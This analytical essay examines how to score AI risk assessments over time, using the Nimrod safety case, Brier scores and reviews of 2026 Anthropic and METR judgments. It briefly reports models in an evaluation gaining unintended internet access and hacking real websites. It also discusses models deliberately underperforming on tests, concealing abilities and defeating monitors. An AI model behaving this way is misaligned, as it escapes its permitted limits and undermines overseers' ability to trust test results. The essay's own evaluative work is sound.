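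That verdict changes if the assessor claimed to have allowed for new methods. In the sketch of an AI safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, plus a set amount of further training. The case expires once the model exceeds those allowances, and the developer must then prepare a new one. If the dangerous ability appears before then, the original case was wrong, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular method.

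Changes in an overall rating are harder to classify. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The first rating was too favourable if the incidents exposed tendencies that the company's models already had in February, but it may have been right when issued if those tendencies first appeared in newer models. Because the two ratings alone don't show which happened, the record needs an explanation of each change, preferably from someone other than the original assessor.

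An assessor can also reach a correct conclusion by a poor argument. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that a survey on the use of the models provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. These problems did not show that the risk was high. If no harm follows, the February judgment will count as a success in a record based only on outcomes. Only a review of the reasoning can show whether an assessor was right for good reasons or by luck.

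### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case contains many claims, which can fail separately. The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod reconnaissance plane is an unusually well-documented example. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan after refuelling from a tanker, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had finished the safety case eighteen months earlier. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the official inquiry quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

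The fire needed fuel and something hot enough to ignite it. A pipe carrying very hot air, the cross-feed duct, ran through a compartment beside a fuel tank. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, written by the regulator of British military flying, sets the safety case against what the inquiry found:

| Claim in the safety case | What the inquiry found | Where the answer was in 2005 |
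|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither | On the aircraft |
| Crews used the duct only when starting the engines | They used it routinely throughout flight, to supply extra air conditioning | With the crews |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and left some ducting bare | On the aircraft |
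| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings were leaking about 30 times a year in 1988, and operational aircraft had a leak a fortnight by 2006 | In service records |

All of these claims could be checked without waiting for an accident. The last one was far off. If the figure covered all the couplings on an aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 Nimrods in the air day and night.

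The document itself also gave reason to doubt it, because BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard at the duct, number H73, was both, according to the inquiry's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Baber, who headed the project team that worked with BAE on the hazard analysis, later said that an explosion in that compartment had been graded "improbable" and should have been graded higher, Army Technology reported. A higher grade would have called for further action, so this grade worked much like an AI threshold judgment.

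Checking every claim in the safety case would still have missed an important hazard that was left out of it. During air-to-air refuelling, fuel could escape from a valve just ahead of the compartment, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep back in through joints and seals. Earlier flights had shown that this could happen, and the inquiry considered it the most likely source of the fuel, followed by a leaking coupling. Anyone checking a safety case therefore also needs incident reports from people who use the system, to find hazards missing from the safety case.

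If the fuel did come from the valve, every part of the aircraft was probably working as designed. A record that listed only broken components would then have omitted the loss of XV230. AI could cause harm in a similar way if a model and its safeguards all worked as their designers intended but were dangerous in combination.

The inquiry also revised one reasonable judgment. The first investigation, a military Board of Inquiry, gave equal probability to the valve and a leaking coupling. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* explains that Haddon-Cave came to favour the valve because of evidence that had not been available to the board. A fair record would list the board's judgment as superseded by new evidence and the claim about when crews used the duct as wrong.

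Investigators needed extensive access to rule on all this. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes an investigation into 30 years of the aircraft's design, maintenance and operation, with help from bodies including the Ministry of Defence and NASA. Enemy forces had cut short the work at the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so investigators relied on photographs and recovered recording equipment. An inquiry into an AI system would similarly depend on logs and a working copy of the model, and a developer could delete both in the ordinary course of business.

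Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and endorsed the view that they should argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe. The name did not catch on, but the second idea would help anyone compiling a record of past judgments, because a later reader could inspect the specific controls listed.

### The assumptions behind an AI safety case

Some AI assessments are already written in a way that suits this kind of check. Anthropic's February risk report divides its argument about sabotage into numbered claims. The first is about what one would expect, given experience with earlier models and the incentives in training. The second is based on the company's alignment tests and includes the finding that the models had no dangerous, coherent goals of their own. A later discovery could undermine the second claim without affecting the first.

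The tests also depend on assumptions that may not appear among the claims. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list ten, three of them about testing existing models. Each one suggests a later event that would show it to be false:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm. This fails if an incident follows a route that they left off their list.
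- A model that fails the test tasks cannot succeed at the dangerous task they stand for. One model that fails the first and manages the second is enough to refute this.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. Another team disproves this by getting a better result from the same version.

The other seven concern forecasts about future models. For example, developers often look for precursors, which are lesser abilities that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. This works only if the precursor appears early enough for a round of tests to detect it before the dangerous ability emerges. If a model acquired both abilities between two rounds, the tests were too far apart.

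Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their assumptions, justify them to outside experts, and halt development if the justifications are inadequate. They think developers may be able to justify assumptions about people misusing existing models, but see no clear way to justify assumptions about models that might act on their own. Their list of assumptions would still be useful as a form for recording judgments. An assessor who had to fill it in on the day of the assessment could not later claim that the judgment had depended on an unstated condition.

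Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that when an assumption about a system's behaviour or safeguards fails, the whole assessment may be invalid. The same flaw can also affect several assessments. If an evaluator used an inadequate prompting method on twelve models, discovering this would cast doubt on all twelve judgments, and the record should mark each of them.

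It should keep superseded versions too. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to release a model. In established industries, they write, engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system goes out of service. They compare AI with aircraft engines, whose safety depends on careful decisions throughout development and not just on the absence of crashes in testing. If AI developers take this advice, their safety cases will change often. Frequent revision would improve the cases, but it would also give their authors many chances to drop a failed claim without comment.

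### A transition table for AI models

Threshold judgments are the closest AI equivalent to credit grades, so they can go into a similar table. In this invented example, an assessor judges 50 models on 1 January and looks at them again on 30 June:

| Judgment on 1 January | Models | Below the threshold on 30 June | At or above it on 30 June | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 40 | 30 | 4 | 6 |
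| At or above the threshold | 10 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

The assessor has revised 4 of the 40 models in the first row upward, which is 10%, or about 12% of the 34 it still tracks. The other six have been retired, which leaves the true rate uncertain, as withdrawn credit ratings do. If all six had the ability and nobody found out, the true rate would be 25%. Developers could reduce this uncertainty by letting an evaluator retest each model shortly before retirement.

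An assessor could easily improve the result in the first row by judging every model to be above the threshold. This would miss no dangerous models but would produce false warnings, which appear only in the second row.

Even with both rows, the table doesn't show how many models the assessor retested. Suppose the assessor retested only 12 of the 30 models listed as still below the threshold and carried the other 18 forward unexamined. The revision rate among retested models would then be 4 out of 16, or 25%. The 18 should have their own column, because otherwise the assessor who retests the least would look the most accurate.

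A revision rate also differs from an error rate. Of the four upward revisions, two might be due to abilities the first test missed, one to new software that made the model more capable, and one to a change in the threshold's wording. Only the first two would correct mistakes, so the error rate would be 5%.

With numbers this small, chance has a large effect. Finding 4 revisions out of 40 is compatible with an underlying rate from about 3% to 24%. Two equally good assessors, each with a true rate of 15%, would differ by four or more revisions about a quarter of the time, and a league table would then rank one well above the other by chance.

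Waiting for more data helps only slowly. A developer that assessed five models a year against four thresholds would take two years to make 40 judgments. Those judgments would also not be fully independent, because models from the same company often share training data and methods, and one blind spot can affect all the judgments.

### Scoring judgments that come with a probability

If assessors attach probabilities to their judgments, readers can score them more precisely. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average, over all the forecasts, of

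(stated probability − outcome)².

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose three assessors each look at the same ten models and estimate the chance that a retest within six months will find a certain dangerous ability. The retests find it in two of the ten.

| Assessor | Forecasts | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
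| A | 20% for every model | (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 | 0.16 |
| B | 0% for every model | (2 × 1² + 8 × 0²) / 10 | 0.20 |
| C | 60% for the two that had it, 10% for the others | (2 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.1²) / 10 | 0.04 |

Assessor A is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happened as often as its probabilities implied. The events it gave a 20% chance happened 20% of the time. But A's probabilities didn't help decide which models needed attention. C's did, and C has by far the best Brier score. It was less well calibrated than A, since both of its 60% events happened and none of its 10% events did. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart, so it is a better headline figure than calibration alone.

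Measuring calibration also takes many forecasts. If an assessor correctly gives a 20% chance to each of 100 independent events, anywhere from 12 to 28 of them could easily happen by luck.

Most published AI risk ratings, such as the "very low" that Bowman and colleagues chose, include no number that could go into such a calculation. Collman and colleagues examined five companies' frameworks and found that none provided for stating probabilities. They want developers to state probabilities, even when these are guesses, and then update them. For rare or novel harms, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend coarse bands, each perhaps ten times as likely as the next, rather than exact figures, because there is no history to derive exact figures from.

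An assessor could easily combine the two positions by giving a percentage for outcomes that will soon be known, such as the result of a retest, and a probability range for catastrophes. A range such as "between one in 1,000 and one in 100 a year" is still vague, but it commits the assessor to more than "low" does and lets readers see when two assessors disagree.

The Brier score is almost useless for the rarest events. Suppose 10,000 forecasts concern events that each have a 1% chance, and 100 of them happen. An assessor who said 1% every time would score 0.0099, and one who said 0% every time would score 0.0100, a difference too small to notice in a published table. The logarithmic score is stricter and gives a 0% forecast an infinite penalty if the event happens, but it also can't reveal the mistake before then.

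### What a clean record can show

If each case independently has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of *n* cases in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose an assessor has approved 20 systems, judging that each had a 1% chance of failing, and none has failed. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of a clean record is 0.99²⁰, or 0.82. If it is 5%, the chance is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. The clean record is therefore a little over twice as likely at the lower rate. A reader who first thought the two rates equally likely should now put about 70% on the lower one, which leaves about a 30% chance that the true rate is five times the assessor's estimate.

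A reader needs 299 clean outcomes in a row, or about 300, to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If the rate were 1%, a run that long would occur less than 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean outcomes in a row put the rate below 3/*n* with the same confidence.

Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case sets a far stricter target of less than one in ten million a year. By the same rule, confirming it from outcomes would take about 30 million years of operation without an incident. Running a million copies at once would not avoid the wait, because copies of one model have the same flaws. If they all respond to the same trick, they should count as something closer to one case than to a million.

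The people responsible for the Nimrod assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. Taken alone, 30 years without losing an aircraft to this hazard would show only that the annual risk to the whole fleet was below about 10%. Even that estimate assumes the risk was constant, but the aircraft were ageing and flying more demanding missions.

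A single catastrophe would nearly refute an estimate of one in ten million, but by then the harm the assessment was meant to help prevent would have happened.

### Whether near misses can fill the gap

The obvious response is to collect more common events. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, happen more often than disasters, as do revised thresholds and failed intermediate claims. Other industries routinely use near misses. According to Collman and colleagues, investigators in the petroleum industry study incidents and near misses partly to find risks the organisation had not recognised and to document each one with either a plan to reduce it or a manager's signature accepting it.

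The Nimrod's history supports this. The fleet had suffered fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and Haddon-Cave says that they caused no alarm. *The Nimrod Review* records that in 1998 an airworthiness review team warned of low manning levels, declining experience and failing morale. The leak figures alone were enough to show, before anyone died, that one claim in the safety case was badly wrong.

Intermediate claims can also be tested many times, whereas catastrophes are too rare to provide enough cases. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring catches at least 99% of dangerous actions by its AI agents. Testers could stage 300 such actions in a few weeks. If the monitoring caught them all, the testers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar actions. If agents attempted ten such actions a year in actual use, the developer could then expect fewer than one to go undetected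 in ten years.

Getting from there to a probability of catastrophe also requires the chance that an undetected action leads to disaster, which nobody has data on. Touzet and colleagues say researchers still need to develop validated links between laboratory tests and real-world risk. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also mislead. Two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time will both fail once in 10,000 attempts if their failures are unrelated, but once in 100 if the same trick defeats both.

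A deeper objection is that a catastrophe may come without any near misses first. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no one can yet show that precursor abilities will appear before dangerous ones. Both might arise together from a common cause, or a small increase in scale might take a model from showing few warning signs to showing all of them. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that there will be enough generations of models before the dangerous ones for forecasters to build a track record.

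Collman and colleagues expect sufficiently capable models to be able to underperform on tests deliberately, and warn that a worrying ability may be detectable only briefly, or never, before a model learns to conceal it. The number of near misses could then fall as the danger rose, or rise for a harmless reason such as better monitoring. If an assessor reported fewer incidents each year, the system could be safer or more deceptive, or the company could be less attentive.

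XV230 gives some support to both sides. Near misses can be worth investigating even when their number is a poor predictor of accidents. The leaking couplings that refuted the one-in-a-million claim were probably not what destroyed the aircraft, so counting them would not have predicted its loss. But someone who investigated the leaks properly might well have looked at where the fuel could go and noticed a hot pipe in a compartment with no fire protection.

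The objection therefore shows that a count of near misses cannot be turned into a probability of catastrophe. It is a weaker objection to using near misses to test the assessor. Whoever put the leak rate at one in a million flying hours had overlooked what the maintainers already knew, and a reader who learned that in 2005 would have had good reason to doubt the rest of the safety case, regardless of how the fuel eventually escaped. But an assessor who predicts test results well may still be bad at judging catastrophes, on which nobody has a record. A published record could therefore give readers reason to distrust an estimate of catastrophic risk, but not enough reason to trust one, and they would still have to judge the estimate by its argument.

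## How earlier AI assessments have held up

Few people have reported whether an earlier AI risk assessment was right. The best-documented cases date from 2026, and nearly all concern Anthropic's models. One of the six judgments below was clearly wrong when Anthropic published it.

| Judgment (all 2026) | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February: the risk of help with known chemical or biological weapons is "very low but not negligible" | Contractors had been using the models with the bioweapon filters off | Wrong at the time |
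| Anthropic, February: the risk from automated research is "very low" | METR's tests, and no public reports of the model automating a key field | Held, though the argument was weak |
| Anthropic, April: Claude Mythos Preview is a "leap" in finding and exploiting software flaws | About fifteen benchmarks, and counts of newly disclosed flaws | Confirmed for exploiting flaws, unclear for finding them |
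| METR, June: Mythos 5 probably cannot fully automate research projects lasting several weeks | A low score on Anthropic's own test of whether a model could replace its researchers | Held so far |
| Anthropic, August: AI speeds up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | METR's estimate of about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3 | Too close to call, and stated too firmly |
| Anthropic, August: the risk from misalignment is "low" | METR agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited | Held so far |

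### The rating that Anthropic changed

In its August report, Anthropic revised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It had since discovered an eleven-month gap in its bioweapon filters, which The Next Web describes in detail.

From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block dangerous answers did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with Anthropic's models and rate the replies. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors vetted them, but Anthropic says many of those vendors could not have screened out the kind of person the filters were meant to stop. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic never reached the company's usual reviews.

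To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, Anthropic had one of its models read every message the contractors sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams produced 757, and another 378 came from people deliberately testing the models. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

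Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the actual risk. It changed the rating anyway, because the February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and because finding one gap made other undiscovered gaps more likely.

The February rating was an error, given what Anthropic could have known at the time. The filters were already off when Anthropic published the rating, and the company could have found this by checking its own settings. A record based only on harm would have listed the rating as a success. As with the Nimrod's fuel valve, the assessment left out the hazard, so checking each written claim would not have revealed it.

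An easier change to overlook in the same report is to Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says that its models may significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. They might have met the old one. The new wording may well be the better measure of danger, but a compiler who recorded only "threshold not met" in both months would miss that the threshold had changed.

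In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz expects developers to reword a threshold whenever a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Mowshowitz also expects them to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even when it technically has not. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good release decisions on this basis, but wants them to need a much stronger reason to change a rule when a model is about to test it.

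### A conclusion that held despite its argument

Anthropic's February judgment on automated research held up better than the reasoning behind it. Its report rated as "very low" the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the assessment in May and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a negative one, and that the survey had other weaknesses. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report's evidence alone.

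METR agreed because, since February, its own tests had indicated that the model could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. An outside body returned to a dated judgment after three months and assessed the conclusion and the argument separately, which is how a track record should work.

After Anthropic saw the criticism and revised the report, METR published an updated review, but it left the original up and recommended reading that instead. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and published both reviews. If METR had kept only the later review each time, readers could not easily have seen what Anthropic first got wrong.

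One of METR's criticisms in May turned out to be important. Anthropic had argued about the danger of AI fully automating research but overlooked that AI might greatly accelerate research well before then. Six months later, METR and Anthropic were trying to establish whether that acceleration had already happened.

### Whether AI had doubled the pace of research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is reached when automation doubles the pace of AI progress from what it was before AI began to speed it up. The company treats this as an early warning. It most fears a far more extreme speedup, in which AI improves AI so fast that the effective scale of the company's systems grows by a factor of between one thousand and ten billion within a year.

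According to Mowshowitz, the August report approached the question in two ways. Anthropic first examined whether its models could replace its whole research staff. It collected problems its researchers had already solved, removed those that Mythos Preview could diagnose reliably, and measured how often each model found the root cause of the rest. Mythos Preview found it 54.8% of the time, Mythos 5 50.3%, and the unreleased Model 2 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%, so it concluded that none of these models could.

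Anthropic then looked at the pace of progress, using an index that combines many benchmark scores. Its Opus models matched the trend extrapolated from earlier progress. The Mythos models were several months ahead of it, but Anthropic did not think AI had caused that jump. It concluded that AI had sped up its work considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Anthropic was less confident of this than before, but SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported that the speed-up was "not believed to be a risk".

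The confidential version of the report was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the confidential version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

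On 5 November, METR published its review of this part of the report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR published a separate estimate of the acceleration on the same day, after spending eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, studying Anthropic's internal records and interviewing staff. It learned when each model became available to most employees, which let it include models the public had never seen. Its central finding was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) METR thought AI was probably responsible for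 most of the increase, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind that view.

Including recent internal models raised an estimate based on the benchmark index from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the public models could have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed.

News reports simplified the finding. AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate covered only improvement on well-specified tasks, and its comparison period was nineteen months.

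*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two statements Anthropic made a day apart. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company said that it does not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. In an earlier version of the filing, it had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

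### Error, definition or new information

New information explains part of the change between August and November. By November, Anthropic had models that did not exist in August, and its filing relied on them. But METR's doubts were about the July models, and the 1.97 came from figures Anthropic already had when it wrote the August report.

Anthropic's threshold counts only the acceleration that automation causes, whereas METR's headline figure includes acceleration from any cause. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 60% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.6, which is below the threshold. The total would have to reach a factor of about 2.7 for AI's share to amount to a doubling, and METR's range includes that figure too.

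The choice of baseline has the opposite effect. AI tools may already have been helping researchers between March 2024 and October 2025. If they made the work 10% faster in those months, doubling that pace would make it 2.2 times the pace before AI. Cotra, who works at METR, read both the assessment and Anthropic's policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Someone who attributed less of the increase to AI could reasonably have disagreed.

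Anthropic's mistake in August was to publish a borderline judgment as if it were fairly clear. The measurement was not badly wrong, since Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and METR's, three months later, was about two. "Not yet" was also the likelier answer on Anthropic's own evidence, because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. If the August report had given the central estimate and said that the true figure might well be above two, the November statement would have looked like a small update.

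The date matters because Anthropic plans to have certain protections in place by the time its models reach the threshold. These include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development that AI systems check for problems, and internal testers who find more ways around its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do. Mowshowitz judged in August that the company was not close to completing them all. If its models crossed the threshold in July, the protections were due before the public knew this was possible.

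### METR's own judgments

METR's June judgment on Mythos 5 has held up so far. The model's score of 50.3% on Anthropic's test, far below 85%, supports that judgment. The November finding does not contradict it, since AI can double the pace of research without replacing the researchers.

METR also said in the same evaluation that its results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. This statement is harder to score because METR did not specify which trend it meant. Mythos 5 might be on a trend line drawn through the most recent models but well above one drawn through the models of 2024 and 2025.

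METR's staff seem to have expected less acceleration than they found. Mowshowitz writes that they had not expected it to be substantial, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The top of Greenblatt's range just reaches the bottom of METR's, so his forecast was probably too low, though METR's estimate does not rule it out. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had given a figure of at least 1.5 in September.

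METR's September evaluations will also be hard to score. In its report on Opus 5.5, METR (2026) set out to assess whether the model would "dramatically" accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said it was not checking compliance with any particular threshold, and one reader could take "dramatically" to mean 1.5 times as fast while another takes it to mean five times.

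The evidence behind an assessment can also make it hard to judge later. Three weeks earlier, METR (2026) had assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly from background trends and information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. If that assessment proves wrong, a fair record would have to show whether METR reasoned badly or Anthropic's information was incomplete.

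### Why METR agreed about misalignment

When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. The Next Web reports that senior people at the company had argued on both sides. This detail comes from Mythos 5, Anthropic's own model, which the company had asked to review the draft. The review also described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic agreed that the criticism was fair but published without reworking the section.

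One reason for lower confidence was that Anthropic had overlooked problems in its own tests. According to Mowshowitz, models in one evaluation had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old evaluations.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

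The review was fairly light, since the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report, without the employee-like access that Anthropic announced that month. Their agreement is therefore a second opinion on Anthropic's argument and provides little independent evidence about the models.

Their reason also limits how long the verdict will last. If the models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough to do serious harm, the verdict could be wrong for the next model even if Anthropic's safeguards don't change. Anthropic's own argument has a similar weakness, because it begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

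Nobody can yet say whether "low" was the right rating. Mowshowitz is inclined to call the risk "medium", and notes that none of these levels has a strict definition.

### The hacking claims for Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding software vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access so they could secure their own software. Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests and had been released without disaster.

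In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered the public evidence on Anthropic's claim about Mythos (*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*). It considered separately whether the model could find weaknesses and whether it could build working attacks from them, because these are different skills.

To measure how well models build attacks, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Although the intervals overlap, Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at building attacks and that its arrival was a major advance.

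The sceptics had relied on real results. *How good is Mythos?*, a post that placed Mythos Preview close to the existing trend, cited two benchmarks in particular. CyberGym tests whether a model can crash a program using a known flaw. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. On a Microsoft benchmark, Mythos Preview scored almost exactly what the trend predicted.

Epoch AI's notes help explain both results. Epoch suspects that leading models have nearly reached the highest meaningful score on CyberGym, partly because some flaws are described too vaguely for a model to work from. The Microsoft result came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and from a benchmark that tests defence by having models write rules for detecting attacks. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Much of the dispute was therefore about two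 different models with the same name, so a track record should identify the exact version behind every judgment.

Epoch AI could not confirm the claim about finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

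When the AI model Mythos Preview checked the code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already scanned the code with several other AI tools, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than those. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so it may have had few flaws left to find.

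*Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reported about 1,300 serious flaws at notable organisations in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. This confirms that organisations were finding far more flaws, but it doesn't show how much of the increase was due to Mythos's ability. Testing that would require giving an older model the same budget and the same code.

The British government's AI Security Institute made a more limited claim, which will be easier to check. It found that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security, and said it would go on to test models against systems with active defences. If the model breaks into well-defended systems in a later test, the original statement will still be correct.

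### Scores that developers revise

Developers also correct individual test results, usually without drawing attention to it. Epoch AI found several cases while building its index. It changed Opus 4.6's CyberGym score to 74% to match a note in the system card for a later model, Opus 4.7. Some OpenAI models had different scores for the same test in different system cards, and Epoch AI used the most recent score. OpenAI had also rebuilt one set of hacking exercises between o3 and GPT-5, so Epoch AI treated the two versions as separate benchmarks.

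Changes like these are normal in technical work and often improve the figures. But a reader of only the original system card will not learn that a number in it was later revised. Someone compiling a track record would have to read every later card to find the revisions, then decide whether each new figure corrected a mistake or came from a different way of running the test.

Corrections to a whole risk rating are much rarer. Anthropic disclosed its filter gap partly to encourage other developers to look for similar ones. The Next Web noted at the time that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

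### Forecasters who grade themselves

Forecasters have the longest published record in AI. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's edition grades them. Of the 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025 that it has graded, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

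The rules are simple enough for AI assessors to copy. Each prediction names an event, a level or a deadline that someone can check within about a year. The forecasters never edit the wording afterwards, and they publish a reason for each verdict. They grade their own predictions and advise readers to be suspicious of partial hits. This advice is sensible for the 2025 predictions, which had two hits, three misses and five partial hits. Counting only full hits gives a score of 20%, and giving half credit for partial hits raises it to 45%.

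Without probabilities, neither 48% nor 57% shows how good the forecasters were. A score of 48% would be superb if most people had given the events a 10% chance, but poor if most people had expected them. The forecasters say that most of their predictions were of unlikely events, which is plausible, but the scorecard does not record how likely anyone thought each event was at the time.

Results also varied by subject. In a July 2026 analysis of the predictions made up to 2024, those about companies and products scored 75% with half credit, those about research 63%, and those about geopolitics and investment 38% each. Geopolitics and investment had only four predictions each, so one more hit in either would have raised its score by 25 points. Safety scored 67%, from three predictions.

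The authors found that they were more often wrong about when something would happen than about whether it would. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. A 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model was also a miss after a year, but later came true.

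A forecast can also look better or worse depending on when someone checks it. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes step by step how AI might automate its own development. Mowshowitz calculates that METR's November estimate puts the real acceleration several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. This comparison covers only one point in the scenario, and the wide range of METR's estimate makes the lead uncertain. It also doesn't show whether the scenario's later, more dramatic events will happen, since their predicted dates have not yet arrived.

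### Which way the errors run

The 2026 risk assessments erred mostly towards too little concern. Anthropic revised its February weapons rating upwards and raised its misalignment rating in August. Its public statement on research speed understated what its private estimate suggested, and both Greenblatt and METR's staff seem to have expected less acceleration than METR found. The main possible exaggeration is Anthropic's April claim about finding software flaws, which remains unproven. The State of AI Report's misses, by contrast, tended to be events that came later than predicted, but many of those depended on investors and governments as much as on the technology.

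This pattern is weak evidence about AI assessors in general. One clear error in six judgments is compatible with an underlying error rate anywhere from below 1% to about 64%. Even that range is too narrow, because calculating it assumes that the six judgments are independent, and five of them came from the same company.

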